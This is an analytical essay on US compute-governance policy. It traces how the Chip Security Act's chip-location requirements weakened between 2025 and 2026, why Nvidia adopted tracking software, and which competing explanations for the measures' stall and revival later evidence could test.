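The original U.S. Senate bill would have required every exported chip to verify its location. The main changes came early, in a 15 July 2025 redraft of the bill that doubled the time allowed and added audits, inventories and certifications to the definition of a security mechanism.

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Redraft, July 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
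|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify the chip's location | Verify the chip's location | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Do audits and inventories count? | The bill doesn't say | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Kill switches | Commerce must study ways to modify smuggled chips | Study dropped; nothing in the bill requires a kill switch | Nothing in the bill requires a kill switch |
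| Checking what a chip is running | Commerce must study it | Study dropped | Not mentioned among the methods to study |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Who must supply data for a record of chips | Exporters with a licence or other authorization | Exporters with a licence or other authorization | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips |
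| Waiver | None | Only after Commerce has tried controls on foreign-made chips | On competitiveness and security grounds |

The July redraft already included the clause on kill switches before China summoned Nvidia at the end of that month and David Reber published his attack on kill switches in August, so neither event can have prompted it. Private complaints from industry may have. At least one set of drafters had already given up kill switches by the time Reber argued against them, but they were still in the bill as introduced, and he may not have seen the redraft.

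By December 2026, reporters' descriptions of the bill reflected the shift away from location tracking. Eastland wrote that it would require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". The word "or" matters because inventory monitoring can be done by a person walking round a data centre with a list, which requires no signing key, trusted servers or assumptions about how fast signals travel.

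Counting also detects theft more slowly than location checks do. If inspectors counted once a year, a smuggler who removed chips at a random moment would have an average of six months before the next count. Quarterly counts would reduce this to about six weeks. A location check could raise the alarm within days, but it can't distinguish a stolen chip from a disconnected one, which an inspector can do by looking. The two methods would work best together, and the bill allows Commerce to require both.

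The bill's registry provision got stronger as its requirement for location technology got weaker. Every version would have let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. At first the department could have demanded this information only from exporters with a licence or other authorization, who may lose track of a chip after the first sale. Under the June 2026 text it could also ask distributors and even the people guarding the building where the chip is kept. This would help with the resale problem if someone in the chain reported truthfully, but the bill would not require Commerce to create the record.

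The government has not estimated the cost to chipmakers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) assessed the version that the House committee approved in March. The office expected BIS to need ten more staff at an average of $240,000 a year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. It put the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but that figure is the threshold at which a federal mandate counts as expensive, not an estimate of what companies would spend.

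That second estimate covers only companies that do not need an export licence but would have to answer questions from Commerce. The office left out the cost of the conditions attached to licences, because American budget law does not treat them as mandates. Those conditions, which include the audits and location checks, would account for most of the expense. The ten new staff would mostly write rules, process licences and prepare reports. The office does not list inspections among their tasks, so it seems to have assumed that companies would pay for the counting.

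### Nvidia's change of position

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, still called on-chip mechanisms untested and potentially infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, called the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift.

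Nvidia also changed its position on rented chips. In July it had warned that a proposal to regulate remote access could have "a material impact on our business". By the end of November it was promising to carry out the BIS rule and supporting a law to authorize it, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. It also planned to hire a chief compliance officer and set up a team to work with intelligence agencies.

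Nvidia's position had changed much more than the technology. Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months before the trade association called such mechanisms potentially infeasible. Since then, the company had gained experience running the software at scale, but no accuracy figures or tests against cheating appear to be public.

Nvidia could say that the two positions are consistent. The association was objecting to a legal mandate on behalf of many companies, some of which may have no such software. Nvidia is setting terms for its own customers, can change them when something goes wrong, and will also send people to check that the chips are there. TechRadar noted that Nvidia had disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. A voluntary scheme with no stated penalty does not have to work as well as a mandate under which an exporter could be taken to court.

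Those differences are real, but they justify "untested" better than "infeasible". A company that requires its customers to install location software evidently believes the software can do something useful.

The pressure on Nvidia changed sharply in the 32 days between the Times report and the announcement. The company lost and regained its chief executive, the government blacklisted one of its major customers, and leaders of both parties backed new chip laws. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Huang's closed session with House members, and the timing is very unlikely to have been a coincidence.

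Nvidia also had less to lose by agreeing to help keep its best chips out of China, because it no longer expected to sell them there. Huang had valued the Chinese market at $50 billion in 2025, but by August 2026 Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centres as close to zero. It still made $2.4 billion in the region in the three months to October, from less advanced chips.

Nvidia's change of position is therefore evidence that location software can be built. It is much weaker evidence about whether the software works well enough to enforce a law, because the company published no new evidence on that question when it changed its mind.

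### What did not come back

The more ambitious hardware proposals did not advance. None of the measures in the defence package would introduce on-chip metering, in which a chip counts its own operations. The July 2025 redraft dropped even the study of what chips were running, and Huizenga's later text did not restore it.

Offline licensing did not return either. By most definitions it is a kill switch, and supporters of the Chip Security Act have been promising that the bill contains no kill switch. Those promises will make it harder for Bill Foster to win support for the chip licences he plans to propose in 2027.

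The international registry came back only as a possible American one. The Commerce Department's record would cover exported chips but not those in the United States, which has much of the world's AI computing power. Foreign governments would have no say in the record and no right to see it. It could help BIS find a missing chip in Johor, but it could not show either China or the United States how many chips the other's companies were using.

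Nobody revived training-run verification in law, although Commerce's record could supply part of the list of chips that inspectors would need for it.

### The demand for a slower pace

People who want AI development to slow down have a different reason to care about verification. In July 2026 some of them made their case in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate on its pace, and for countries to cooperate.

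Amodei's second and third steps create a problem that Shavit's scheme was meant to solve. A company that slows down while its rivals secretly carry on loses ground, so each company needs some assurance that the others are slowing down too. Evaluators inside a company can provide part of that assurance by reading training logs and talking to staff. But they can't inspect a training run at a site they don't know about, and a Chinese company is unlikely to let in an American evaluator. To cover these cases, governments would need to know where the chips are and have some way to check what they were used for.

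The Chip Security Act would do very little to help verify that developers keep a promise to pause. It does not require checks on what a chip is running, and it exempts chips in the United States, where American companies do much of their training. A developer in Texas could break its promise using only chips the Act does not cover.

Safety concerns led to proposals in Congress, but these relied on paperwork and audits. Lau and colleagues reported that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Auditors could check this using a company's records, without any change to its chips. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties started an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write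 AI bills and respond when systems malfunction.

Neither the letter nor the essay is known to have led to a funded programme on hardware verification by 4 December. Only a few months had passed, and the first step Amodei proposed needs no special hardware. The demands for a slower pace and for keeping chips from China were still separate, with different supporters, and only the second had a bill close to becoming law.

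## What each reading predicts, and how far events can separate them

Both sides can cite the revival of 2026 as evidence. Those who blame lost political demand can say that the Chip Security Act moved once Nvidia was in trouble, while those who blame the designs can say that the version that moved no longer required location checks. It is easier to judge between the two readings after working out what each one predicted, before looking at what happened.

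### The predictions

If compute governance stalled because it lost political demand, the mechanisms were sound and should return once politicians want what those mechanisms do. They should return soon after that, say within a year, because nobody has to redesign them. They should also work with technology that already existed when they stalled. Lawmakers should want something close to the first published design because they would have no reason to change it.

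If flaws in the designs caused the stall, we would expect lawmakers to bring back only the cheap, mature parts after a political shift. Where they doubted a technique, they would let an agency or the companies choose another. Once the measures were in use, smugglers and others would exploit the gaps that critics had already described.

Nobody wrote these predictions down in 2025, and criteria for testing them that are chosen afterwards can favour one side. The most important choice is what counts as a return of demand. In November 2026 politicians became keener to keep chips from China, but not obviously keener to inspect American training runs. The absence of training-run verification therefore doesn't count against the view that lost demand was the problem.

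| Mechanism | Demand: back soon | Demand: no new engineering | Demand: close to first design | Flaws: only cheap, mature parts return | Flaws: technique left open | Flaws: old gaps reappear in use | Do both readings predict the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Held | Partly held | Failed | Held | Held | Too early | Yes for the return, no for the changed design |
| Chip registry | Partly held | Held | Failed | Held | Held | Too early | Yes for the partial return |
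| Cloud customer checks | Held | Held | Partly held | Held | Partly held | Too early | Yes |
| Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule | Failed | No test | No test | Held | No test | No test | No, favours flaws |
| Operating licences, including offline licensing | Failed so far | No test | No test | Held so far | No test | No test | No, favours flaws |
| Developers' reports on training runs | No test | No test | No test | Failed | No test | No test | No, favours lost demand |
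| Training-run verification and on-chip metering | No test | No test | No test | Held | No test | No test | Yes |

The mechanisms that came back are the least useful evidence for choosing between the readings. Cloud customer checks took effect a week after Jensen Huang resigned and needed no new technology, which fits the view that only demand had been missing. But the checks were cheap and mature, so people who blame the designs would have expected them to return too. Huang's resignation can't fully explain their return, because BIS had already made customer checks a condition of chip sales to China in January.

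Parts of the international registry that researchers proposed in 2024 have reappeared in national reporting rules. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists product codes and computing power among the details exporters must report each month for some sales to five countries. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. If Malaysia shared those figures with BIS, officials could compare what sellers said they shipped with what buyers said they received. That would be useful, but far more limited than the proposed registry.

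The Chip Security Act's sponsors gave up mandatory location checks in July 2025. This looks like better evidence of design flaws, but lost political demand could also explain it. The White House was reluctant to act at the time, and sponsors who are short of votes may weaken even a well-designed bill to win support.

By November 2026 the sponsors had much more leverage and could have tried to restore the stronger text, but they don't appear to have done so. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chip bills "underwent minimal changes". That slightly favours the design reading, although negotiators with a few weeks to finish a defence bill had good reason not to reopen a settled compromise.

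The text had already become weaker earlier that year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the version that the House committee passed in March. That version required Commerce to mandate tracking "to the maximum extent practicable" and to make companies report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place. The June text from the U.S. House of Representatives only requires Commerce to follow its own recommendations, and it makes the reporting duty optional. Rehman suspects that pressure from the chip industry led to at least the longer deadlines. If so, the changes are better evidence about the industry's influence than about whether location checks work.

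Three rows of the table separate the readings better. The AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas needed no new technology, and they served export control, for which demand was rising. Yet BIS formally rescinded them in the same document that tightened controls on rented chips. Trump's officials had promised to abolish the rule, so reviving it would have embarrassed them, but none of the three chip bills is known to restore the quotas either. The strain the quotas put on relations with friendly countries seems to have been a real flaw.

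Operating licences also serve export control, since they could disable a smuggled chip. Even with Nvidia weakened, supporters of the Chip Security Act still promised that it contained no kill switch. This favours the design reading for now, but Bill Foster has not yet introduced his proposal for chip licences, and a month is a short time in which to judge.

Developers' reports on training runs, by contrast, suggest that political demand was lost. A company can write one from records it already keeps, and Executive Order 14110 had made such reports compulsory. If cheap and mature measures return, this requirement should have returned. It seems not to have done so because the people in power didn't want it enough.

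### When both causes are necessary

Both readings can also be true of the same mechanism. Suppose a government adopts a measure when the value those in power place on the result, multiplied by the chance that the measure works, outweighs the measure's drawbacks. A fall in political demand lowers that value, while a design flaw lowers the chance that the measure works or adds to its drawbacks.

With invented numbers, a location check might have a benefit of 10, a reliability of 0.8 and a cost of 6. It passes because 10 × 0.8 is 8, which is more than the cost. If a new administration values the benefit at only 7, the product drops to 5.6 and the check fails. With a reliability of 0.95, the product would be 6.65 and the check would still pass.

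This check failed both because demand fell and because the check was unreliable. With only one of these problems, it would have passed, so nobody can divide the blame between them.

The reliability a measure needs is its cost divided by its benefit. In this example that is 60% before demand falls and about 86% afterwards. The political shift therefore changes the outcome only for mechanisms whose reliability is between those two figures. Less reliable mechanisms would have failed under either administration, and more reliable ones would have passed under both. If the benefit drops below 6, even a perfectly reliable mechanism fails.

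Nobody knows the real numbers, but the proposals seem to fall at different points on this scale. Training-run verification was probably too unreliable to pass even with strong support, because inspectors could not recognise a forged transcript. The reporting duties in the executive order probably failed because the new White House saw very little benefit in them. Location checks could easily fall in the middle, where both causes mattered.

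The revival is just as ambiguous. If the benefit of the original check recovers from 7 to 9, it passes again with 7.2, although nobody has fixed its design. If the benefit stays at 7 but lawmakers reduce the cost to 5, it also passes, with 5.6. In 2026 politicians valued tracking more and the bill required less of companies, so we can't tell from its progress which change was decisive.

Passing the bill would not prove that its design was sound, either. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), written by a former congressman who opposes the chip bills, describes a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. There was enough political demand to pass the law, but its main drawback appeared only later.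 The comparison is a stronger argument against a strict licence requirement than against a yearly inventory, which gives a buyer much less reason to find another supplier.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon described a similar dependence in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He thought problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop in three largely separate "streams". A crisis or an election may open a policy window, a short period in which advocates can bring the three together. A measure is likely to pass when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready and politicians are willing to act.

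In 2025, officials already recognised the problem that location checks were meant to solve, and the checks were nearly ready, but the White House was not willing to require them. In November 2026 the scandal and the election created an opportunity to legislate, and the sponsors had a bill they had been revising for eighteen months. Foster's chip licences weren't ready in time. A proposal with sound engineering can therefore miss its chance because nobody has finished writing it.

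Kingdon's account also suggests that weak demand can later look like a design flaw. Operating licences needed years of funded research before anyone could offer them as a ready solution. CNAS had asked for a first step in January 2024, but no development programme followed, and when the window opened almost three years later, the hardware still didn't exist. The design was immature partly because too few people in government had wanted it earlier, but someone looking only at 2026 would blame the design itself.

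This chain of causes doesn't explain the flaws in every proposal. More money might not have solved the problem of forged transcripts, and it would not have settled who could switch off chips in another country.

### A blocked majority

Another explanation, which divides the causes differently, is that most politicians wanted these measures but a rich opponent stopped them. In the model, Congress might have put the benefit of tracking at 10 and the White House might have put it at 7. The measure needed approval from both, so averaging the two values would hide the obstacle posed by the lower one.

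This explanation predicts large votes in favour before the opponent weakened, and quick progress afterwards. Both happened. The House committee voted 42–0 for the Chip Security Act seven months before the scandal, and congressional leaders agreed to include it within weeks of Huang's resignation. There are also signs of blocking inside the administration. The law firm WilmerHale noted that BIS described its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and took this unusual wording as evidence that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

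However, members can support a popular bill in committee when they expect someone else to stop it, so the 42–0 vote may exaggerate how much they were willing to give up for it. The election could also explain the speed. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* pointed out that Republican leaders had an incentive to settle their own terms before Democrats took over both chambers in January.

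A blocked majority explains the 2025 delay to chip tracking well. It explains much less about the 2024 cloud proposal, which stalled in the department that proposed it, and nothing about training-run verification, which never had majority support.

### Demand for export enforcement only

Another possibility is that Washington always wanted to enforce export controls and never wanted to regulate compute to make AI safer. If so, measures aimed at China should return, but measures aimed at American developers should not, however cheap or mature they are.

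This reading fits the table better than either of the original two. The November rule covers overseas data centres, and the Chip Security Act exempts chips in the United States. This reading also explains why the least demanding safety measure, developers' reports on their training runs, did not return, without the awkward assumption that such reports were difficult to design.

Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting duties on American developers, partly on safety grounds, so some demand for safety rules did exist in one branch of government for fifteen months. That demand may also be growing again. One proposal that Lau and colleagues described after the election came from Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, and called for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. Neither measure requires a special chip,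 so politicians may come to want safer AI without wanting compute governance.

This explanation also doesn't account for some failures. Country quotas and operating licences would both have served export control, which was still in demand, but neither came back because the methods were too costly or too alarming.

### An ordinary delay

Perhaps compute governance moved at a normal pace in 2025, and people who say it stalled looked too early. Most bills never become law, so one that might still pass nineteen months after its introduction has done well. Chips with new security features take years to develop under any government.

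That seems reasonable for the Chip Security Act and the hardware proposals. It doesn't work for the cloud rule, which remains unfinished almost six years after Trump ordered Commerce to propose it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 while it was in force, so it was not delayed. BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule two days before the rule's compliance date.

If the stall was an ordinary delay, it should also end without a scandal. The Chip Security Act had reached the Senate's planned defence package by July 2026, which supports this explanation. But the GAIN AI Act got further a year earlier, passing the full Senate, and negotiators still removed it. The normal process could have taken the Chip Security Act as far as the final talks, but it might not have got through them.

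### Software that matured in the meantime

Both the politics and the technology changed between 2025 and 2026. Nvidia announced its location software in December 2025, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the software became generally available in May. A lawmaker who doubted in 2025 that anyone could build such a system had less reason to a year later.

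In the model, reliability and benefit rose together. If reliability went from 0.8 to 0.9 and benefit from 7 to 8, the score would rise from 5.6 to 7.2. Either change alone would have raised the score just above a cost of 6, so the result wouldn't show whether better software or better politics was responsible.

The order of events helps a little to separate the two readings. The House committee voted unanimously in March, before the software was generally available, so the demand in Congress did not depend on it. The agreement with the Senate came afterwards. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him tracking was feasible, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that this goes further than anything the company has said in public. If he is right and they spoke early on, the technology was less of an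 obstacle than it seemed, but the date of the conversation is unclear.

The software may also have matured because of the politics. Nvidia announced it seven months after Tom Cotton and Bill Huizenga introduced their bills, and a company that fears a mandate has reason to build its own version first. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how much the bills influenced the decision. If they influenced it at all, the software became more reliable partly because of political demand, and treating reliability and demand as separate causes would understate the importance of politics.

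The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance is equivalent to a third of a millisecond in a signal's round trip, and such accuracy would be more than enough to tell Malaysia from China. But a best case doesn't show how often a chip in its declared location fails the check or how well the check resists cheating, so it can overstate how far the technology had come.

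### Signs to watch from 2027 to 2029

The next three years should provide better evidence, because officials will have to put some of these measures into practice. The dates below for the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act assume that Trump signs the defence bill in late December 2026. The Chip Security Act dates also assume that its final text is close to Huizenga's June version.

| Date | What to watch | If lost demand was the problem | If the designs were the problem |
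|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2027 | Licence deadline for overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold | Operators apply for licences or drop customers, and BIS punishes those that do neither | Chinese customers split their use between unlinked operators |
| July to December 2027 | Commerce's report, proposed rule and final rule on chip tracking | Commerce requires location checks in high-risk countries, roughly on time | Commerce relies on audits and company statements, after delays over technical problems |
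| October 2027 to 2029 | Public money for on-chip research | Funded prototypes survive attacks | Funded prototypes fail in the ways critics described |
| During 2028 | Share of tracked chips that are missing | It falls where Commerce enforces the rule | It stays high despite enforcement, or smugglers move to chips outside the system |
| December 2028 | Commerce's first assessment of stronger mechanisms | Evasion is rare or expensive | Evasion is common and cheap |
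| Mid-2028 to 2029 | Any thaw in relations with China | Even mechanisms that work well lose support | Cheap and useful mechanisms survive, and troublesome ones disappear |

A late or weak tracking rule would be difficult to interpret, because either technical problems or Commerce leaders' dislike of the law could explain it. A public trial in Malaysia and Singapore would help distinguish these explanations. If chips in their declared locations often failed the check, Commerce would have a good technical reason to choose audits. Reluctance would be the more likely explanation if Commerce chose audits without running a trial.

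Rehman notes that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random ones, so a smuggler could prepare for the inspectors. A rule requiring short-notice visits would be a much fairer test of the design than one with yearly visits on a known date.

Diversion will be hard to measure because nobody has a reliable starting figure. Better tracking could make the number of known cases rise even as smuggling falls, so the share of chips missing from a random sample would be more informative than the number of arrests. The number of penalties may not be very informative either, because the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to lead BIS to deny more licences but very few additional people or companies to face penalties.

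Smuggling could also fall for reasons unrelated to tracking. The Townhall article says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Chinese companies that can buy enough good chips at home have less reason to pay smugglers. A fall in diversion would be better evidence that tracking works if it were larger in countries where Commerce required checks than in similar countries where it didn't.

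Trade figures may give the earliest warning of evasion. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers after the United States tightened its controls on China. A similar jump in chip imports by a country outside the November rule's list would suggest that buyers had moved again. It wouldn't prove smuggling, since that country might be building data centres.

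The June text would also make Commerce estimate what it would cost to defeat the tracking mechanisms at scale. The usual smuggling estimate implies that a smuggled chip is worth about $36,000 to $50,000. The check would deter only careless smugglers if faking a chip's location cost $500, but it would deter most if faking it cost $50,000 per chip. Commerce's estimate would be some of the best evidence on design flaws, provided the department paid skilled attackers to try to defeat the mechanisms and published the result.

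Funding for on-chip research is the clearest test of the two readings for the more ambitious hardware. The funding decision would show whether there is political demand, and the prototypes would then show whether the designs work. Without funding, it would remain unclear whether they do. The bill would let Commerce support research into stronger mechanisms, but the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate covers only staff pay, so any serious programme to build chips would need a separate budget. The first full opportunity to provide one is the federal budget year that begins in October 2027.

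Spending the money on a programme to disable smuggled chips would suggest that demand was still for export control. A programme that tested ways to verify training runs, including in American data centres, would be the first strong sign of demand for compute governance as a safety measure.

Relations with China could change the demand for compute governance. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China could end after 18 months, in mid-2028. If Chinese companies could then buy those chips legally, smuggling them would be much less profitable and the US government would have less reason to track them. A new president will also take office in January 2029.

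The Business Times argues that putting export controls into law would stop a president from trading them away. A law is harder to abandon than the November rule, which BIS could stop enforcing with an announcement, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. But under the June text, Commerce could reduce tracking to an occasional inventory without asking Congress.

Mechanisms with a good record would provide especially useful evidence. If location checks had worked cheaply for a year and officials still dropped them when relations improved, lost demand would be the obvious explanation. If officials dropped them while relations were hostile and smuggling was common, the designs would probably be to blame.
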